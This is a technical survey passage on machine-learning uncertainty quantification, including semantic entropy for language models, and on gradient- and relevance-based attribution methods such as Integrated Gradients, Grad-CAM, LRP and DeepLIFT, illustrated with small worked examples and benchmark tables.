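Most researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if we knew which model was right, the epistemic uncertainty would essentially disappear, and the entropy of that model's prediction would be aleatoric. Since we don't know, we average each model's entropy over the posterior.

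*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questioned this reading by listing properties that the measures ought to have and showing that the measures lack some of them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) works through the objections with numbers. Suppose Ann knows that her coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Bob knows nothing about his coin, so he considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob seems more ignorant, but the mutual information is 1 bit for Ann and only 0.28 bits for Bob. This is because the measure depends on how far the candidate models lie from their average, and Ann's two candidates are as far from it as possible.

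Another objection is that shifting a range of probabilities without changing its width should not change the measured uncertainty. If the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85, the mutual information is 0.043 bits. Moving the range to 0.3–0.7 lowers it to 0.039 bits. Alamri and colleagues reply that both results follow from measuring error by the logarithm of the probability. With squared error, the second discrepancy disappears. They therefore regard the proposed properties as constraints on the choice of loss, not as universal requirements.

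Other critics object to the categories themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, lists several competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including how many models fit the data, how much those models disagree, and how far the input is from the training examples. The same simple case can have maximal epistemic uncertainty under one of these definitions and minimal under another. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use two terms for too many distinct quantities.

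Young's proof concerns the usual textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Suppose there are two types of input, A and B. The label of each type-A input is a fresh coin toss, while all type-B inputs share one label, decided in advance by a single hidden toss. If the training data contain only type A, they provide no information about type B, however many examples there are. The mutual information for a type-B prediction stays at 1 bit, so this standard measure classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic. But more training data of the same kind would never reduce it, so it isn't epistemic under the textbook definition, even though one labelled type-B example would remove it entirely.

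No classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition in this case. Young therefore proposes a third category for uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce. The problem also arises when type B is present but rare. If it makes up one example in 10,000, a data set much smaller than 10,000 will barely help. An ensemble may also miss this uncertainty. If every member has correctly learned to give 50% to each label for type B, the members agree perfectly and their mutual information is zero.

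Alamri and colleagues report that Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction by arguing that the alleged failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks. On their view, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the recorded features or the type of model. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Houses with identical figures have different outcomes, and more sales records won't change that, but recording the location would explain much of the difference. Similarly, when Alamri and colleagues fitted very small networks to classes with a curved boundary, the networks were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data did not help, so the excess looked like noise, but it vanished when they used wider networks.

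The distinction is worth keeping because it affects what a user should do. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts a weather forecaster who is confident that the chance of rain is 50% with one whose estimate of 20% rests on little data. Only the second forecaster has an obvious reason to gather more data. But this defence of the distinction treats reducibility as a fact about the whole situation, which a formula applied to five networks' outputs can't establish. It is safer to read the formula's two terms as average entropy and disagreement, and to test whether new data would reduce the disagreement.

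Tests so far give limited support to the usual interpretation. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) compared methods on text classification. On restaurant reviews, an ensemble's epistemic score had a correlation of only 0.20 with its errors, and its aleatoric score had one of 0.35 with how often human annotators had marked an aspect of the review as unknown. Dropout did slightly worse on both. A separate output trained directly on the annotators' disagreement reached 0.74. Toure and Stephens also cite findings that the two estimates often rise and fall together across inputs.

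Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty should have the advantage, since labels for purely noisy examples are wasted. On one synthetic data set, an ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy over the labelling rounds when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. A plain network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. Hofman and colleagues caution that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty could be responsible, and that the rankings change from one data set to another.

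### How the methods compare

Hofman and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty scores detect unfamiliar images. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. "Near" images resemble the training classes without belonging to them, and "far" images are more obviously different. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

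| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

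Dropout barely helped on ImageNet and worsened results on CIFAR-10. The ensemble beat the plain network modestly in every column. On far ImageNet images, temperature scaling achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain with a single network. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet but fell below the plain network on CIFAR-10. Gillis and Trappenberg, drawing on earlier studies, had rated its last-layer version near or below softmax confidence for this task, so its value seems to depend heavily on the setting.

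The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but it keeps the range of probabilities that the members give to each class instead of only their average. It had the highest or nearly the highest score in every column, which suggests that averaging loses some of an ensemble's value. Ensembles also did best on the test that withholds the most uncertain predictions, but the differences were small. On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 0.935, the plain network 0.927 and dropout 0.921.

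Much of the ensembles' reputation comes from tests under data shift, where the classes stay the same but the images change. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) corrupted images with increasing severity and measured accuracy and calibration at each level. Both got worse for every method, but they deteriorated least for ensembles, and dropout generally did worse than ensembles. Good calibration on clean images only weakly predicted good calibration on corrupted ones.

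In later work, Gillis and Trappenberg still regard ensembles as the gold standard, but they say the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Some common measures also exaggerate this advantage unless researchers control for calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, because training five networks takes five times as much as training one. A user without enough computing power for an ensemble might get much of the benefit from temperature scaling or from a distance-aware network such as SNGP.

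### Semantic entropy for language models

Training five copies of a large language model is rarely affordable, so researchers usually sample several answers from one model. They group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do in their calibration tests. Suppose a model asked the same question ten times answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" four times and "Lyon" twice. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. Grouping the two Paris wordings leaves eight answers against two and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

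The second number is the semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. A second language model forms the groups by checking whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they go into separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The idea is that an invented answer tends to change from one sample to the next.

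Semantic entropy has since become a standard tool. In November 2026 Hofman and colleagues included it in their software as one of two state-of-the-art methods for language models. The other, spectral entropy, measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into groups. But Gillis and Trappenberg consider the field still largely heuristic. Researchers validate semantic entropy by checking that it correlates with errors, and it has no guarantee that would hold for a new model, prompt or subject. Conformal methods for generated text offer such a guarantee, but so far only for narrow kinds of output.

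Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same false answer all ten times, so the score misses consistent errors. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, which were poorly calibrated in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues.

Because all the samples come from one model, semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained mainly on English that is uncertain in a language with little training text. More text in that language would help. An ambiguous question can produce equally varied answers, but the remedy in that case is to ask what the user meant. Hofman and colleagues' software tries to separate these two sources of uncertainty with input clarification, which compares the answers to several clarified versions of the question.

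## Attribution by gradients

Uncertainty scores do not show which parts of the input led to a prediction. The attribution methods that require the least computation try to identify these parts using the input gradient, which takes only one backward pass.

### The gradient map

In a linear model, the weights show how strongly the score depends on each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks by approximating the network near one photograph x₀ with a linear function. If S is the logit of the chosen class, the first-order Taylor expansion is

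S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀.

The weights wᵢ are the input gradient. They tell us how the score would respond to a very small change in each pixel.

A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest, so slopes of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 become a single value of 0.9. The heatmap therefore doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the class score if they were brighter from pixels that would lower it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justify dropping the sign because it depends on the background as well as the object. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, while brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it stand out less. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, but that signs were useful for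 handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard data set.

Gradient maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although their network was trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. But finding the object differs from finding the pixels that the network used, since a network may recognise a boat by the water around it.

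A slope also differs from a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula for the capital that two investments produce after ten years:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into x2. If someone invests $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, however, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from x1. The gradient is the right tool for deciding what to change, but working out where the existing money came from requires a different calculation.

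### Gradient times input

The simplest such calculation multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For the investments, gradient times input gives the correct contributions of $105,000 and $10,000. In a ReLU network it works only in part, because the linear formula for each region of inputs also has a constant, which the method leaves out. In the capped-sum network at (0.3, 0.3), the constant is zero, so the two inputs' scores of 0.3 add up to the output of 0.6. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so both inputs score zero although the output is 1.

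Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe FullGrad, which accounts for the constant by also multiplying each bias by its gradient. At (1, 1), it assigns the whole output to the output unit's bias. This describes the arithmetic correctly but doesn't show a user that x1 and x2 caused the rise from 0 to 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to make heatmaps sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none. If the software represents black as 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the heatmap for a black ball on a white background would never highlight the ball.

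### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes vary sharply between almost identical images. To illustrate this, they gradually added a tiny amount of noise to a photograph. The picture still looked the same to a person and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially.

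SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

where ∇S is the input gradient and each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

In the capped-sum network, the gradient rule returns zero at the corner (1, 0), although a slight decrease in either input would lower the output. Noise makes the sum of the inputs fall below 1 in half of the copies, where the gradient is (1, 1), so SmoothGrad gives 0.5 for each input. At (1, 1), the sum is 2, and noise with σ = 0.2 brings it below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, so the scores are about 0.0002. SmoothGrad can therefore smooth out abrupt local changes, but it doesn't solve saturation.

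The noise also pushes some pixel values outside their valid range. A fully black pixel is already at the minimum, so half of its noisy values are darker than black, which no real photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that such impossible values cause up to 12.6% of the remaining speckle.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, using 200 random images, because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does. If the network does respond erratically to small changes, a smooth map hides this, making it a better guide to the network's average behaviour around the photograph but a worse one to its behaviour at the photograph itself.

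### Integrated Gradients

To deal with saturation, a method has to look beyond the neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed starting from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and moving in a straight line to the input x. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of each feature along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that feature:

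IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the output to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For an image, the points in between are increasingly bright versions of it.

In the capped-sum network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5, where the inputs sum to 1, and (0, 0) after that. The average gradient along the line is therefore 0.5 for each input, and each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to the output of 1 and are equal, as symmetry requires.

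This sum is an example of completeness, which holds for any baseline. To prove it, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the line. The chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus then give

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

The corners in a ReLU network don't affect the result as long as the line only crosses them, because the output has no jumps.

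Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. With four evenly spaced points, α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the capped-sum network has a nonzero gradient only at the first, so each input scores 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1. With 100 points, the total is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far off.

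According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. It gives them a unit, so a score of 0.3 stands for 0.3 of the change in the output, whereas a slope of 0.3 has no such interpretation. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it provides only one equation for as many unknown scores as there are features. In the capped-sum network, for example, scores of 1 and 0 would also add up to 1.

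Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added further requirements. A feature that never affects the output should score zero, and two networks that compute the same function should produce the same scores, even if their layers differ. They chose the straight-line path because it treats interchangeable features alike. Several sets of such requirements single out Integrated Gradients, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that each of these results covers only a class of methods chosen in advance. The proofs help a user understand what the scores mean, but they can't establish that the scores measure what the user needs to know.

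The method has helped to find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. They found that the network could not tell these atoms apart because its design did not properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

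### What the baseline does

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input matches the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, whatever its role in the prediction. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the heatmap leaves out the black parts of the animal. A white baseline would leave out the white parts instead.

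This follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing information. If black represents missing information, a black pixel is treated as contributing nothing, even when it is part of a black whale. Medical records raise the same problem. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. An all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for a prediction that the patient is in danger.

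The baseline can also change how features share the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), each input scores 0.5. From (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1, because only x2 changes between the baseline and the input. Both answers are correct, but the first explains the difference from an input where both features are absent, and the second from an input where only x2 is absent. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a heatmap fully.

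Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single colour:

| Baseline | Idea | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the photograph | Removes detail, as poor eyesight would | Gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Most distant valid image | Changes every pixel as much as possible | Still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Random noise | Favours no particular colour | Misses pixels that happen to match the noise |
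| Average over many baselines | Avoids depending on one image | Needs more computation and a choice of which images to include |

Expected gradients is a version of averaging that draws its baselines from the training data. The capped-sum network had the training examples (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The other two baselines give only zeros, because the output is already 1 at both of them. Each input's average score is therefore 1/6. The two averages sum to 1/3, which is the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 2/3. Completeness still holds, but the scores now account for the difference between this output and the average output over the training examples.

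Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which baseline is best. A sensible choice depends on what the user wants to compare the input with. Some fields have a natural candidate, such as a healthy patient's test results. Photographs have no obvious equivalent, so it helps to check whether the main features of a heatmap remain when the baseline changes.

### Other paths

The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. In the capped-sum network, if we raise x1 from 0 to 1 and then raise x2, the output reaches 1 before x2 changes, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Raising x2 first reverses the scores. Completeness holds in both cases because the proof works for any smooth path and for several smooth paths joined end to end. Averaging each feature's score over all the orders in which the features could be changed gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory.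 Here that value is again 0.5 for each feature.

Researchers have tried other paths mainly to reduce speckle. For a typical photograph, the output rises quickly near the black baseline and then stays almost level for the rest of the line. On the level stretch, individual pixels can still have large slopes that cancel out. If one pixel has a slope of 5 and another of equal brightness has a slope of −5, the output doesn't change, but both pixels accumulate large scores. Split Integrated Gradients leaves out the level stretch. If it stops once the output has covered 90% of its rise, the scores add up to 90% of the difference in output between the baseline and the photograph.

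Guided Integrated Gradients still accounts for the full difference in output between the baseline and the input, but it follows a different path between them. The straight path brightens all pixels at the same rate (Kapishnikov, 2021, *Guided Integrated Gradients*). The guided path starts with the pixels that currently have the smallest slopes, moves them to their final values, then recalculates the slopes and repeats. In an example with a flower pot, the resulting map had less speckle outside the pot. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no baseline colour.

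Wang and colleagues conclude that speckle persists despite all these changes, and report that researchers mostly blame the attribution methods for it, not the networks. This may be right, but a cleaner map isn't enough to establish it, because a path that avoids large gradients will produce a less speckled map even if the network is sensitive to the pixels involved.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level gradient maps can also look almost the same for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog" in a picture containing both. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The units there respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but their positions still correspond to locations in the image.

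Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Finally, the software enlarges L to the size of the photograph and draws it as a heatmap.

Each step discards some information. Stopping at a late layer loses fine detail. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps are 14 × 14, so each value covers a 16 × 16 pixel square of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The heatmap can locate the cat but can't show whether its stripes mattered. Averaging the gradient loses the differences between positions, so a pattern gets the same weight wherever it appears. The weighted sum then merges the maps, so a user can't tell which patterns were responsible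 or whether evidence for and against the class cancelled out.

The ReLU removes the remaining negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only evidence in favour of the class, and found that the maps located objects less well without it. But it also prevents users from seeing what counted against the prediction. Enlarging the map turns a coarse grid into smooth patches without adding information, so the map looks more precise than it is. Software usually also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so weak evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence.

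Grad-CAM produces maps that differ clearly between classes. It also drew boxes around objects more accurately than gradient maps did, with an error rate for the top prediction of 56.5%, compared with 61.1%, on the same VGG network.

### What HiResCAM repairs

Besides blurring the result, the averaging step can highlight places that the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a single feature map might have two positions, with values 2 and 1 and gradients −1 and 3. If the logit is a weighted sum of these values, the left position contributes −2 and the right position contributes 3. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 1, so its map is (2, 1), which is brightest at the left position even though that position lowered the logit.

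HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

L(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives (−2, 3), the true contributions. The method is again gradient times input, with the feature maps as the input. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the logit is exactly the sum of these products plus a bias, so the map shows how much each position added to or subtracted from the logit.

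This guarantee is limited. Many popular networks, including the standard ResNet, average each feature map before the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a map, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient has no effect and the two methods produce identical heatmaps. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method, and saturation can occur in the extra layers. Where the guarantee holds, it applies to positions in the last feature maps, not to pixels, and a value in those maps usually depends on a wider area of the photograph than the square it covers in the heatmap.

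Where the methods differ, the more accurate map may look worse. Draelos and Carin modified two networks to end in one fully connected layer, and asked people to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps from one of them. For most classes, people more often judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Yet HiResCAM gives the exact contributions in these networks, so Grad-CAM's closer match came from its errors. On chest scans, such errors could mislead a doctor. One network used the lungs to detect two lung abnormalities, but Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had relied on the heart and the body wall.

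## Attribution by passing the score backwards

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by computing the gradient at many points. Another family of methods needs only one backward pass but changes what that pass computes. These methods start with the score of the chosen class and divide it among the units in the layer below. They then divide each unit's share the same way, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels.

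### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method passes a quantity they call relevance backwards through the network. The output unit's relevance is its score, f(x), and the relevance in every layer should add up to f(x).

This conservation requirement doesn't determine the shares. Bach and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier where every input receives the same sign as the output. The total is correct, but no pixel can ever count against the class. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing the relevance. The basic rule makes each share proportional to the input's contribution. If input xᵢ reaches unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and

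Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ.

In a network with biases, each bias bⱼ receives part of the score, so the pixel scores usually don't add up exactly to f(x).

When the contributions to a unit almost cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares can become enormous. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 would divide one unit of relevance into 300 and −299. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

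Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance. The gamma rule instead gives extra weight to positive connections. Without biases, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / [Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose two ReLU units without biases take the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Unit A has weights (3, −1), so its output is 3 − 2 = 1. Unit B has weights (1, 1), so its output is 1 + 2 = 3. The network's output is their sum, 4, so A has a relevance of 1 and B has a relevance of 3. Under the basic rule, A passes 3 to x1 and −2 to x2, while B passes 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The total relevance is 4 for x1 and 0 for x2.

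| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only | 2 | 2 | 4 |

As γ grows, the gamma rule's results approach the last row. In practice, ε is much smaller than 1. Lowering x2 from 2 to 0 would leave the output at 4, because x2's effects on A and B cancel. The basic rule reflects this, while the positive-only rule gives x2 half the credit.

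Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a standard combination for image classifiers, which uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers, a separate rule in the first convolutional layer, and the gamma rule in all other convolutional layers. γ is usually 0.25. Readers need to know these settings to interpret an LRP heatmap, just as they need to know the baseline to interpret an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

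LRP doesn't require slopes, so it also works on classifiers that aren't neural networks. Bach and colleagues applied it to an older type of classifier that counts local patterns in a photograph. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, and patches of wood and plaster scored as evidence for a cat, apparently because they looked like fur.

### When LRP is gradient times input

In the example above, the output near (1, 2) is 4·x1, so gradient times input also gives scores of 4 and 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs and ε is negligible, using the epsilon rule throughout gives the same scores as gradient times input. To pass back through a nonlinear function g, the epsilon rule multiplies by g(z)/z, while the gradient uses the slope of g at z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

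Sarpong and Commey state this result for networks without biases, but the proof allows biases as long as they keep their own shares. Other nonlinear functions break the equivalence. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has a slope of about 0.25, but g(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for sigmoid networks.

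The equivalence means that LRP has the same problem with saturation, so both inputs of the capped-sum network again score 0 at (1, 1). The gamma rule doesn't help, because the hidden unit is zero there and strengthening a connection from a zero unit has no effect.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids saturation by dividing up a change in the score instead of the score itself. The program runs both a baseline and the actual input through the network and records how much each unit changes between them. At a nonlinear function, the Rescale rule of Shrikumar and colleagues replaces the slope with a multiplier:

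m = Δy / Δz

Here Δz is the change in the function's input and Δy the change in its output. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. Like slopes, multipliers are multiplied along each path, and the products are added across paths. A feature's score is its overall multiplier times the change in the feature.

For the capped-sum network with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the calculation is:

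- The number entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, so Δz = −2.
- The hidden unit falls from 1 to 0, so Δh = −1.
- The multiplier of the ReLU is −1 / −2 = 0.5.
- The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input has an overall multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

Each input changes by 1 and therefore scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and match those of Integrated Gradients.

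DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Take a single unit ReLU(x − 10), which outputs 0 until x passes 10. At x = 10.001 the output is only 0.001, but gradient times input assigns 10.001 to x and −10 to the bias. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.001 to x.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually correlated very highly with Integrated Gradients, which makes DeepLIFT a fast substitute. But the two can diverge when a network multiplies units together, as some recurrent networks for text do. Their example is ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), which outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). If the multiplication passes back its ordinary slopes, the Rescale rule gives each input a score of 1. The scores then sum to 2 instead of 1, so completeness fails.

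The Rescale rule can also give no credit to an input that affects the output. For example, a small network can compute the minimum of two inputs as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1) the rule gives x2 the whole output of 1 and x1 nothing, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer because x2 is the smaller input along the straight line from (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. It gives each input 0.5, which is also the Shapley value.

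### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods change the backward pass more simply, by discarding negative signals at each ReLU. Deconvolution, or deconvnet, passes on every positive signal. Guided backpropagation passes on a positive signal only if the ReLU was active when the network processed the photograph. The table shows what each method passes on when a signal of 3 or −3 arrives.

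| Number that entered the ReLU | Arriving signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that neither method can identify negative influences on the output. Both methods can also miss positive influences. In the capped-sum network, raising an input lowers the hidden unit, which raises the output. The signal passed back to the ReLU is −1, so both methods discard it and give each input a score of zero, even at (0.3, 0.3), where the gradient is (1, 1).

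Guided backpropagation nevertheless became popular because its images show the object's outlines sharply. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that this sharpness comes largely from the input photograph. They proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters. Such a network is untrained, so a sharp image need not reflect anything a network has learned.

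A two-pixel patch with values (1, 0) illustrates the mechanism. A filter responds to this patch if its first weight is positive, so (1, 2) and (1, −2) both respond. Guided backpropagation multiplies each filter that responded by a positive number and adds the results. If both multipliers are 1, the sum is (2, 0), which is a brighter version of the patch. The ordinary gradient also allows negative multipliers. With 1 and −1, the sum is (0, 4), which looks nothing like the patch. When there are many random filters, guided backpropagation cancels the differences between them and the patch remains. The overlapping patches then combine to form the photograph.

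Small patches make it easier for guided backpropagation to reproduce the input image, because each patch needs fewer filters. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, while the ordinary gradient produced only noise. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse image than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Deconvolution also produced noise until they added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Pooling mostly selects units that responded to the photograph, which makes deconvolution similar to guided backpropagation.

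In a trained network, the reconstruction is partial. The first layer contains edge detectors, so patches without edges tend to disappear, and later layers filter out more of the background. This makes the object stand out, but the filtering is almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided backpropagation image.

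*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a more favourable reading, in which such images show the input information the network used in a decision instead of scoring the inputs. It notes that these methods have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. On this reading, an image might show that a copyright tag was not filtered out, but a user would still need another method to tell whether the tag made "horse" more likely. Guided backpropagation also fails a test in which researchers randomise the network's weights.

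### Why positive-only rules forget the class

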